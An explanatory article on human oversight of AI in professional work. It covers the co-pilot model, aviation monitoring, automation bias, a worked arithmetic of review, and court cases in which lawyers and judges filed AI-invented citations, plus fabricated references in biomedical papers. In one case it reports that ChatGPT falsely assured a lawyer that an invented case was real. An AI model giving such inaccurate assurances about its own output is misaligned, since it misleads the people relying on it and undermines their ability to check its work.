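# Human supervision of AI in law, medicine, research and the military

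## What supervising an AI means, and where the co-pilot model comes from

Human supervision of artificial intelligence, also called human oversight, means that a person can understand, check, correct or stop an AI system's output before or while it takes effect. In professional work, an AI system usually drafts a document, recommends a diagnosis or flags a target, and a qualified person reviews the output, decides what to do with it and is responsible for the result. This is called the co-pilot model, after the "copilot" products that software companies began to sell in the early 2020s. Lawyers, doctors, researchers and soldiers now work under some version of it and are expected to notice when the AI is wrong.

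The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a more demanding definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). At least one person must actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if that person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

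Engineers describe the person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it, as when a lawyer signs a brief before filing. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car. A human out of the loop can't step in before the action takes effect, though someone may read the logs later. A clerk who approves every recommendation unread is still in the loop, because these terms don't describe how well the person checks.

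### Two kinds of co-pilot

An airliner normally carries two qualified pilots: a captain, who commands, and a first officer, or co-pilot. According to *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, an article from the aviation-safety library SKYbrary, the captain decides before each flight which of them will fly, either for the whole flight or for a part such as the approach and landing. That person is the "pilot flying". The other is the "pilot monitoring", who watches the flight path and the colleague's control actions and handles support duties such as communications. Crews typically swap roles on the return leg, so co-pilots spend much of their working time flying.

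Aviation was slow to treat monitoring as a job in its own right. The second pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying". In *AC 120-71A* (2003), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained that it preferred "pilot monitoring" because crew studies, accident data and pilots' own experience all pointed to that pilot's vital role as a monitor. Twelve years later, the agency was still finding airline manuals that did not clearly define the two roles. According to AIN's *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015), it urged operators to make the monitoring pilot explicitly responsible for watching the current and projected flight path. It also advised that a pilot flying who had to turn to something distracting should first hand over the controls, with the assignment and acceptance both spoken aloud. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring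 Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) gave further guidance on defining and training the monitor's duties.

Accidents drove much of this. US investigators had compiled a long list of cases in which inadequate monitoring contributed, and the FAA's *ACT ARC Reco 16-4*, an advisory committee recommendation, singles out Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214. In each case, a professional crew whose own lives were at stake failed to observe and respond to a critical event affecting the flight path. The committee partly blamed weak company procedures and poor training.

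The software industry took up the word "copilot" in June 2021, when GitHub (2021), a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts programmers' code, announced a preview of an "AI pair programmer" in *Introducing GitHub Copilot*. The tool suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. In March 2023 Microsoft extended the name to Word, Excel, Outlook and the rest of its office software. "You're always in control," Microsoft (2023) told customers in *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers would decide what to keep, modify or discard. Microsoft said the drafts would sometimes be right and at other times "usefully wrong", and that the software would prompt users to review and fact-check them.

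Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this a deliberate design decision. In an interview with Inskeep (2023), *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, he described the product as a copilot rather than an autopilot, with the human in control and everything the software generates treated as a first draft. Inskeep had tried Microsoft's search engine before the interview, and it had credited Nadella with a book of poems that does not exist. Nadella answered that designers should build for human involvement and teach people to correct mistakes while the technology improves. That is a reasonable answer, but Nadella could recognise this error without research, while most users would usually have to check the output. He also told the broadcaster CNBC that in the copilot era "humans are in the loop versus being out of the loop", as reported in Synthedia's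 *Satya Nadella Says We are Moving from the AI Autopilot to Copilot*.

The promise, then, is machine speed under human control. But the name puts the software in the co-pilot's seat while the work falls out the other way. When the AI produces the draft and the person checks it, the AI is the pilot flying and the person is the pilot monitoring. The person also holds that role on every flight, with no return leg on which to swap, and the partner is a system that may give no sign of being out of its depth. (Some products do keep the cockpit arrangement: Kenyan clinics have used an "AI clinical copilot" that flags possible mistakes in the clinician's own work.)

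The products have since moved further in this direction. At Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event (2025), Nadella described GitHub Copilot's progression from code completions to chat, then to edits across several files, and finally to agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Programmers who accept or reject one suggested line at a time are still writing the program, but when they receive a finished change across many files, they have to work out what the agent did and why.

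### Bainbridge on the monitor's job

Psychologists studied the monitoring role long before language models existed. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation*, by the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983). It deals with industrial process plants, and takes some examples from the flight deck, where automatic controls run the process and an operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. The designers of such plants often regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, but they make errors too, and they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little support. A later engineering paper, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, makes the general point that people are part of any such system, so taking them off the controls does not remove human error from it.

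Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, which showed that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 closely fits her description. The EDPS recounts that the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show on her phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Investigators also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to keep her attention on the road.

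Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, and considered attention the smaller of its problems. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to make sure it does the job well. The computer takes more factors into account, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task itself, it is hard to see why it would be reliable for this.

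Physical skills also decay without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at running the process by hand. Yet operators are asked to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than average. They also lack a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

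As remedies, she recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gracefully. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she recommended that the computer reach them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

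Some of this does not apply to a lawyer reading a draft brief, who can stop and look up a case without the situation getting worse. Firms also often adopt language models because they are fast rather than because they are better than the staff. The argument that the supervisor's task is impossible applies fully only where the AI outperforms its reviewer, or where the reviewer has no independent way to find out the truth. Elsewhere, the obstacle is the time, skill and access a person needs to establish whether an output is correct. Bainbridge gives an example of this too, a 1980 study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to the workload.

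### Automation bias

People who work with a decision aid tend to accept its output and discount evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias, and it leads to two types of error. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose because the software recommended it. In an omission error, the person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because the software raised no alert. Checking every statement in an AI draft guards against commission errors but does not reveal what the draft leaves out.

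*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives the standard theoretical account. It reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the slack monitoring of equipment that usually works. Researchers had mostly treated the two as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The person then neglects the automated task because it seems to run by itself. Automation bias, they argued, depends on similar processes and is more than a faulty rule of thumb about whom to trust. Its strength varies with the person, the situation and the automation.

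They found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. They also found that automation bias affects both groups, that it occurs in teams as well as in individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. On this evidence, an employer does very little by telling staff to check the AI's work carefully.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. They first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimates in view. Half the patches in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, in line with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did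 not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the experts' general reliance on the AI. Experts with more experience or more confidence in their unaided judgement relied on it less. The sample was small and the task was an online exercise, but because the experts first worked alone, the study could identify correct answers lost to the AI's advice, which overall accuracy scores hide.

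### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. Let *r* be the wrongful override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Errors in the final decisions then come from two places: wrong outputs that slip through, *e*(1 − *c*), and correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, (1 − *e*)*r*. So:

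residual error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, that is, if *e*·*c* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*r*.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that all errors count the same, and that a reviewer who catches an error corrects it rather than replacing it with a different mistake. For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 outputs from each of two systems, catching 40% of the errors and wrongly overriding 1% of the correct outputs.

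| Per 1,000 outputs | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 20 | 4 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 30 | 6 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Errors after review | 39.5 (3.95%) | 15.9 (1.59%) |

Review cuts the weaker system's error rate from 5% to 3.95%, but the same reviewer raises the better system's error rate from 1% to 1.59%, because there are fewer errors to find and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. Rearranging the condition shows that review helps only when *e* is above *r*/(*c* + *r*), which is about 2.4% for this reviewer. A reviewer who still spoils 1% of correct outputs would have to catch more than 99% of the errors to lower the better system's error rate.

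This isn't enough to justify abolishing review, because some errors are more serious than others. With the better system, review would still be worth having if the average error it removes is more than about two and a half times as harmful as the average error it adds. The comparison is also only with the AI working alone. Researchers who pool experiments on human–AI teams often apply a harder test by asking whether the team does better than either the human or the AI working separately.

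Telling reviewers to leave the AI's output alone unless they are sure lowers the wrongful override rate, *r*, but it will probably lower the catch rate, *c*, as well, since both depend on how willing a person is to disagree with the machine. Both rates are zero for a reviewer who never disagrees. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, makes the related argument that the discipline as a whole tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to be controlled, although few of its own solutions would work without that variation.

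The table also makes the reviewer of the better system look too good, because it holds the catch rate, *c*, at 40% in both columns, and there are good reasons to expect *c* to fall as errors become rarer. Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor effectively once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time, and on Parasuraman and Manzey's account their attention goes to their other tasks. It is partly sensible for a busy professional to check less when an hour of checking turns up one mistake instead of five. The errors that survive in a better system may also be harder to spot, though that will vary from system to system. If *c* drops from 40% to 20% in the second example, the reviewer finds two errors per 1,000 outputs, still spoils about ten correct ones, and leaves a residual error of 1.79%. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to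 keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

### Four conditions for meaningful supervision

The EDPS adopts a 2024 list by Sterz and colleagues of what operators need to keep the catch rate high without a matching rise in wrongful overrides. They need a means of overriding the system, access to the relevant information, the agency to use their power, and intentions that fit the role. The evidence on skill and time pressure suggests grouping the requirements slightly differently, as information, time, competence that does not depend on the AI, and authority to refuse.

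A supervisor needs information to compare the output with, such as the original documents, the scan or the sensor data. The system's own explanation is a poor substitute. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written case descriptions. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

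The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment, as the EDPS points out, while deciding whether it shows an offence takes longer. Organisations usually buy these systems to speed up decisions, so they are tempted to cut review time first. Social media moderators, for example, may have only seconds to assess each item an automated filter flags.

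The reviewer has to be able to do the task, or at least recognise a bad answer, without the AI. This independent competence is the condition most likely to lapse unnoticed. Reviewers who learned the work before the AI arrived may lose the skill through disuse, and their successors may never acquire it.

Authority to refuse can exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In the formula's terms, an adviser who spots a wrong classification but may not change it has a catch rate of zero. Incentives can have the same effect without any prohibition.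 Under Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for validating each debt notice. But management set targets for the number of notices issued, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

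## Lawyers and judges who relied on invented citations

Lawyers keep filing documents that cite hallucinated cases, which a language model generated as if they were real, and several judges have issued rulings that cite such cases. Yet legal research ought to be an easy case for the co-pilot model. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, lawyers support an argument by citing earlier court decisions, and each citation gives the case's name and the volume and page where the decision appears. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether the case exists. Lawyers learn to do this as students, have the authority to change a draft, and risk punishment if they mislead a court.

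### From Mata to Flycatcher

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in federal court in the Southern District of New York. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several decisions. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases, and both lawyers stood by the cases even after the airline's lawyers could not find them. In June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company that follows such orders, the judge found bad faith by both lawyers, based partly on "acts of conscious avoidance". Conscious avoidance means suspecting that something is probably false and deliberately not finding out.

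The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had expected the publicity around *Mata* to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he now calls naive. Two years after *Mata*, Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer who practised alone, submitted false citations to the same court in three filings.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla set out the history in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* on 5 February 2026. Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement. Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue, and on 20 June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against it. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented a different defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. The final tally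 was 14 invented cases out of 60. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive database subscription and could not verify some of his citations. He then asked MacMull to check a corrected draft, and MacMull refused. Feldman claimed that he had already told the court about the errors, which was false, so MacMull told the court himself.

When Failla ordered him to explain, Feldman sent a florid response that discussed ancient scribes and clay tablets and contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. The words he quoted as coming from the *Mata* decision were not in it but in an article on a law firm's website. In August, two weeks before a sanctions hearing, he submitted another brief that relied on a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He needed a different *Himmelstein* case, which several earlier filings, including his own, had cited correctly. He blamed a clerical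 error during a final check of the citations.

At the hearing, Feldman described his method under oath. He had looked for cases on Google Scholar, Google Search and vLex, an affordable research service with some AI features. He then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, running some of the arguments through vLex, using the citation checker Paxton AI, and finally running the brief "through AI to check again". He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases, at a bar association library, but he said he hadn't had time to go. He agreed that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

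Feldman theorized that the automated check had inserted bad citations, which he mistook for corrections. Failla found this incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases. The process was unsound on either account, because none of the three rounds ended with a person reading the cited decision. If Feldman was right, the extra rounds introduced errors into citations that had been correct.

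Failla found that Feldman either knew his citations were false or consciously avoided finding out, and that this was bad faith. She considered milder penalties, but repeated warnings had changed nothing, so she entered default judgment against his client, Affable Avenue, which lost without a ruling on its defence. Its remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). On 9 October 2026, Failla also awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs. He had asked for $43,086.59, but she cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman, a solo practitioner, had a limited ability to pay (The National Law Review, 2026). Feldman argued that MacMull's work had been unnecessary, but Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to report faulty citations.

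### When every reviewer relies on another

Larger firms have several lawyers review a brief. If three reviewers each caught half the invented cases, and each checked as carefully as a sole reviewer would, only one invented case in eight would get through. This calculation no longer holds when the reviewers rely on each other to catch the invented cases.

Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes a firm of about 440 lawyers that defended the Chicago Housing Authority and, after the trial, filed a brief citing a case that the plaintiffs' lawyers could not find. The drafter, a partner with eleven years' experience, had used ChatGPT. She told the court she had known that other partners would review her work. They did, but apparently neither she nor they looked up the case. Lead counsel said he did not see checking the cases as part of his final review.

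The firm's policy required any lawyer using AI on a brief to review the output meticulously, but it did not define the job of later reviewers. It had replaced a stricter policy that required approval from the IT department and the firm's leadership. The drafter said she had not understood that ChatGPT could make up case law, but ignorance is a weak explanation because she and several colleagues had published articles on the dangers of using AI without verification.

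In December 2025 the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000. It criticized the lawyers most for what they did after the error came to light. Lead counsel had described the problem as one citation out of 58, but the plaintiffs then found 14 places where cited cases did not support the brief's claims.

In Louisiana, by contrast, human review worked, but the lawyer made poor use of it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a lawyer wrote a motion with Claude, and a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors, then filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions or misrepresented. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour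 course. The clerk's discovery was a reason to distrust every quotation in the draft, but the lawyer treated it as a list of errors for the same system to fix. Unless a model consults the actual decision, it may replace one invented quotation with another.

Review also tends to fail with the last lawyer to sign. American courts often require lawyers from elsewhere to work with a local one, who may see the brief only when it is finished. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers on both sides of a case a total of $8,000 in June 2026, barred two of them from her district for two years and warned local counsel against serving as a "rubberstamp". Keckley (2026) reports a more lenient outcome in Delaware that November. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional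 rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

### Judges' own review procedures

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. One of them, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the company CorMedix. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, later wrote to Neals and listed the company's complaints. CorMedix said the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they never made, quoted passages that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of cited cases.

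In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research. Chambers policy forbade this, but he had only communicated the policy orally. An early draft then went onto the public docket before the usual review, which includes citation checks. He has since put the ban in writing. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that his corrected opinion reached the same result.

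Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. In a second letter, Grassley (2025) pointed out that the order also misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) gave almost the same explanation as Neals: a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting, and chambers had posted an early, unreviewed draft. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight". He said that a second clerk would now review every draft independently, and that staff would print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

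Both explanations imply that the normal review would have caught the errors, but the evidence from Wingate's chambers suggests otherwise. He replaced the faulty order within three days, and the replacement cited a nonexistent appeal decision. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, as writing that this emerged only at their own oral argument. By then Wingate had incorporated the replacement into a longer-lasting injunction. Either the replacement also skipped the standard review, or the review missed an invented case in an order that chambers already knew to be suspect. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court threw out the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The panel strongly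 criticised Wingate's legal reasoning as well as his citations.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, shortly after both withdrawals. It advises judges and staff to verify all AI output independently and reminds them that they remain accountable for it. The office also acknowledged that it does not systematically track such incidents in court filings nationally. Since then an Oklahoma state judge has told an investigator that he used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). (The EU's AI Act has its own duties for AI that courts use.)

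### The duty to check

American judges have mostly punished these lawyers under rules that predate AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that lawyers must, at a minimum, read the authorities they rely on and thereby confirm that those authorities exist and are valid. The court referred the lawyer in that case to its grievance panel. Failla applied the same standard to Feldman. Even if his explanation were entirely true, he had submitted cases without reading them.

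Carelessness alone doesn't always justify a penalty. In New York's federal courts, a judge acting without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing one. Conscious avoidance counts as bad faith, and lawyers find it harder to deny as the risk becomes common knowledge. Edwards told the Louisiana lawyer that ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse.

Lawyers also cannot pass the duty to somebody else. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a lawyer let others file papers with his court login. One brief contained a line introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text", evidently left over from an AI tool. The judge awarded the defendants $85,056 and referred the lawyer for discipline a second time.

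The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, is ethics guidance and does not bind courts. It applies the existing duties of competence and supervision to generative AI, so lawyers who manage others must also make sure that juniors and assistants use it properly. Vaquill AI notes that the opinion requires managing lawyers to set clear policies, and that how much checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. That flexibility makes sense for an internal summary, but it leaves firms to decide how much checking is enough. For court filings, *Park v. Kim* sets a minimum level of checking that applies however good the tool is.

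In June 2025, the English High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that this duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. It said written guidance was not enough and called on the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical measures. Penalties could range from a public admonition to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

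Seventeen months later, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the same court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. A policy on chatbots can easily miss this kind of use, because the lawyer may not think of a search engine as an AI tool.

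### What the counts can and cannot show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that it had 712 cases in December 2025. It had about 1,600 by June 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill AI analysed the American entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with another 361 in 2026 by early October. Most of the lawyers' cases ended far more mildly than *Flycatcher*. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, and the median among entries with a monetary figure is $3,000.

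Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, cautions that he does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. A filing enters the database only if someone notices the problem and a court deals with it in a decision. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. The count therefore gives neither an error rate nor a catch rate, and its growth could come from wider use of AI, closer scrutiny by judges and opponents, or both. Comparing the reliability of different tools would require knowing how many lawyers use each, and the database doesn't name the tool in most of the American lawyers' entries. The Straits Times nonetheless reported that the data suggested specialist legal products were more reliable than chatbots.

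Direct tests better show how often the tools are wrong. Specialist research products typically use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of real documents and a language model then writes an answer from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these products. The tests date from 2024, and the researchers included some deliberately difficult questions. They also counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real source that did not support it. The rates are therefore not comparable with Feldman's 14 invented cases out of 60, and current products may do better.

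These tools can still make mistakes. In *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. Human review is worth having at error rates anywhere near the measured range, since even the hypothetical reviewer in the previous section reached the break-even point at an error rate of about 2.4%.

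*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students did six legal tasks using OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, vLex's retrieval-based Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made the students more productive on most tasks. Students using o1-preview handed in some hallucinated material, while those using Vincent handed in about as much of it as those working without AI. This is encouraging for retrieval tools, though the participants were students doing set exercises, and the models are now about two years old.

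### Why a check that takes minutes does not happen

If a lawyer can look up a citation in three minutes, a brief with 60 citations takes three hours. Reading enough of each case to confirm that it supports the argument might take another twenty minutes per case, bringing the total to 23 hours. These timings are illustrative, but they show how verification can use up the time the AI saved. Feldman pleaded lack of time, and Charlotin's database shows time pressure contributing to other cases.

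Invented citations are also hard to spot by reading a draft. Legal citations follow a fixed format that a language model imitates easily, and as Charlotin told the news agency AFP, no lawyer knows every past case. Most of the citations in a bad brief may be genuine. A lawyer who checked five of Feldman's 60 citations at random would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one invented case. For the Chicago brief, the chance would have been about 9%, if lead counsel's figure of one in 58 was right. A spot check is therefore likely to catch a draft with many invented citations but miss one with few, which can still lead to a $60,000 penalty.

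Many lawyers try to save this time by having software check the citations. That can work if the software matches each citation against a database of real decisions and reports the ones it can't find. Asking a language model whether a case is real is a much weaker test, because the answer may be as unreliable as the draft. Neals and Wingate both said that their commercial citation checkers contain AI and that their clerks verify the results. Charlotin is testing his own AI tool for spotting hallucinations and doesn't promise that it will be error-free.

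Warnings have had little visible effect. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's findings on automation bias. The penalties may also be too small and too uncertain to change habits. A lawyer who skips checking citations saves hours every time and is only sometimes caught. Charlotin points out that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Edwards, for example, granted part of the Louisiana lawyer's motion.

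Someone outside the team that made the error often catches it. Another party's lawyers found the invented material in *Flycatcher* and the Chicago case, and the defendants' lawyers alerted both federal judges. The National Law Review suggests that the award to MacMull may give lawyers a financial incentive to look for invented citations. But this safeguard exists only in litigation, because no opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every case in a contract or a letter of advice before the client relies on it.

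### Real cases that do not support the claim

A reviewer can catch an invented case simply by searching for it and finding that it isn't there. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York lawyer claimed to have cross-checked her citations by hand. Judge Gabriel Gorenstein did not believe her, because a manual check would have exposed the fakes instantly, and he fined her $2,500. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, he counted only cases that nobody could locate or that had nothing to do with the point. He left out real cases on the right topic if she had completely mischaracterised what they decided, though he called those citations "grossly misleading".

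A reviewer who wants to catch a citation of that kind has to read the decision, separate the holding from the judge's passing remarks and compare the holding with the sentence in the brief. Whether the brief misdescribes the decision can be a matter of judgement, since lawyers have always described precedents in the way that best suits their clients. In the Chicago case, the opponents first noticed the one decision that did not exist. They found the fourteen misdescribed ones later, when they prepared a motion for sanctions and had a reason to examine the whole brief.

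Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites LawDistrict, a commercial source, which broke down 3,609 documented errors by type. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Invented cases are the easiest to prove, so misrepresented cases probably make up a larger share of undetected errors.

Retrieval tools may further reduce the share of errors that are invented cases. They draw on real documents, so a link in the answer will usually open a real decision with the right name. A reviewer who checks only that much has ruled out the error such a tool is least likely to make. Researchers who check the references in AI-written scientific papers face the same difficulty.

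Deleting an invented case is not enough either, because the model may have made up the legal rule along with the citation. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that lawyers had removed fake cases but kept the statements of law, which the court called a cover-up. The lawyers' side owed $110,204.38, the largest amount among the American entries that Vaquill AI analysed.

A lawyer who reads every cited case closely can still miss what the AI left out. To find a missing precedent that would defeat the argument, the lawyer has to research the question independently, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

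## Researchers checking AI-written papers and proofs

Scientists cite earlier papers much as lawyers cite earlier cases, and language models invent both kinds of citation. A scientific paper usually has more readers before publication than a legal brief has before filing. The co-authors, an editor and several peer reviewers, who are experts from outside the team, read the paper, but few of them look up the references.

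### Invented references in published papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the largest count of fabricated references so far, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. His team checked references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers dated January 2023 to February 2026 from the free archive PubMed Central. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software looked up each reference's identification number and compared the record with the title given in the paper. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the title. The team classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the cited paper existed under another number.

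The team checked 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and between January and mid-February 2026 it reached one in 277. (The twelvefold rise in many headlines refers to the number of invented references per 10,000 papers. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.)

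These figures are more likely too low than too high. The team put the software's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. But according to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate how many invented references the software missed. The team also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so the excluded references may well include a larger share of invented ones.

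Topaz and his colleagues could not establish what caused the sharp rise, which began in mid-2024, about when the first papers written with widely available language models would have reached print. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have contributed. The invented references look convincing. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented, and all 18 fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

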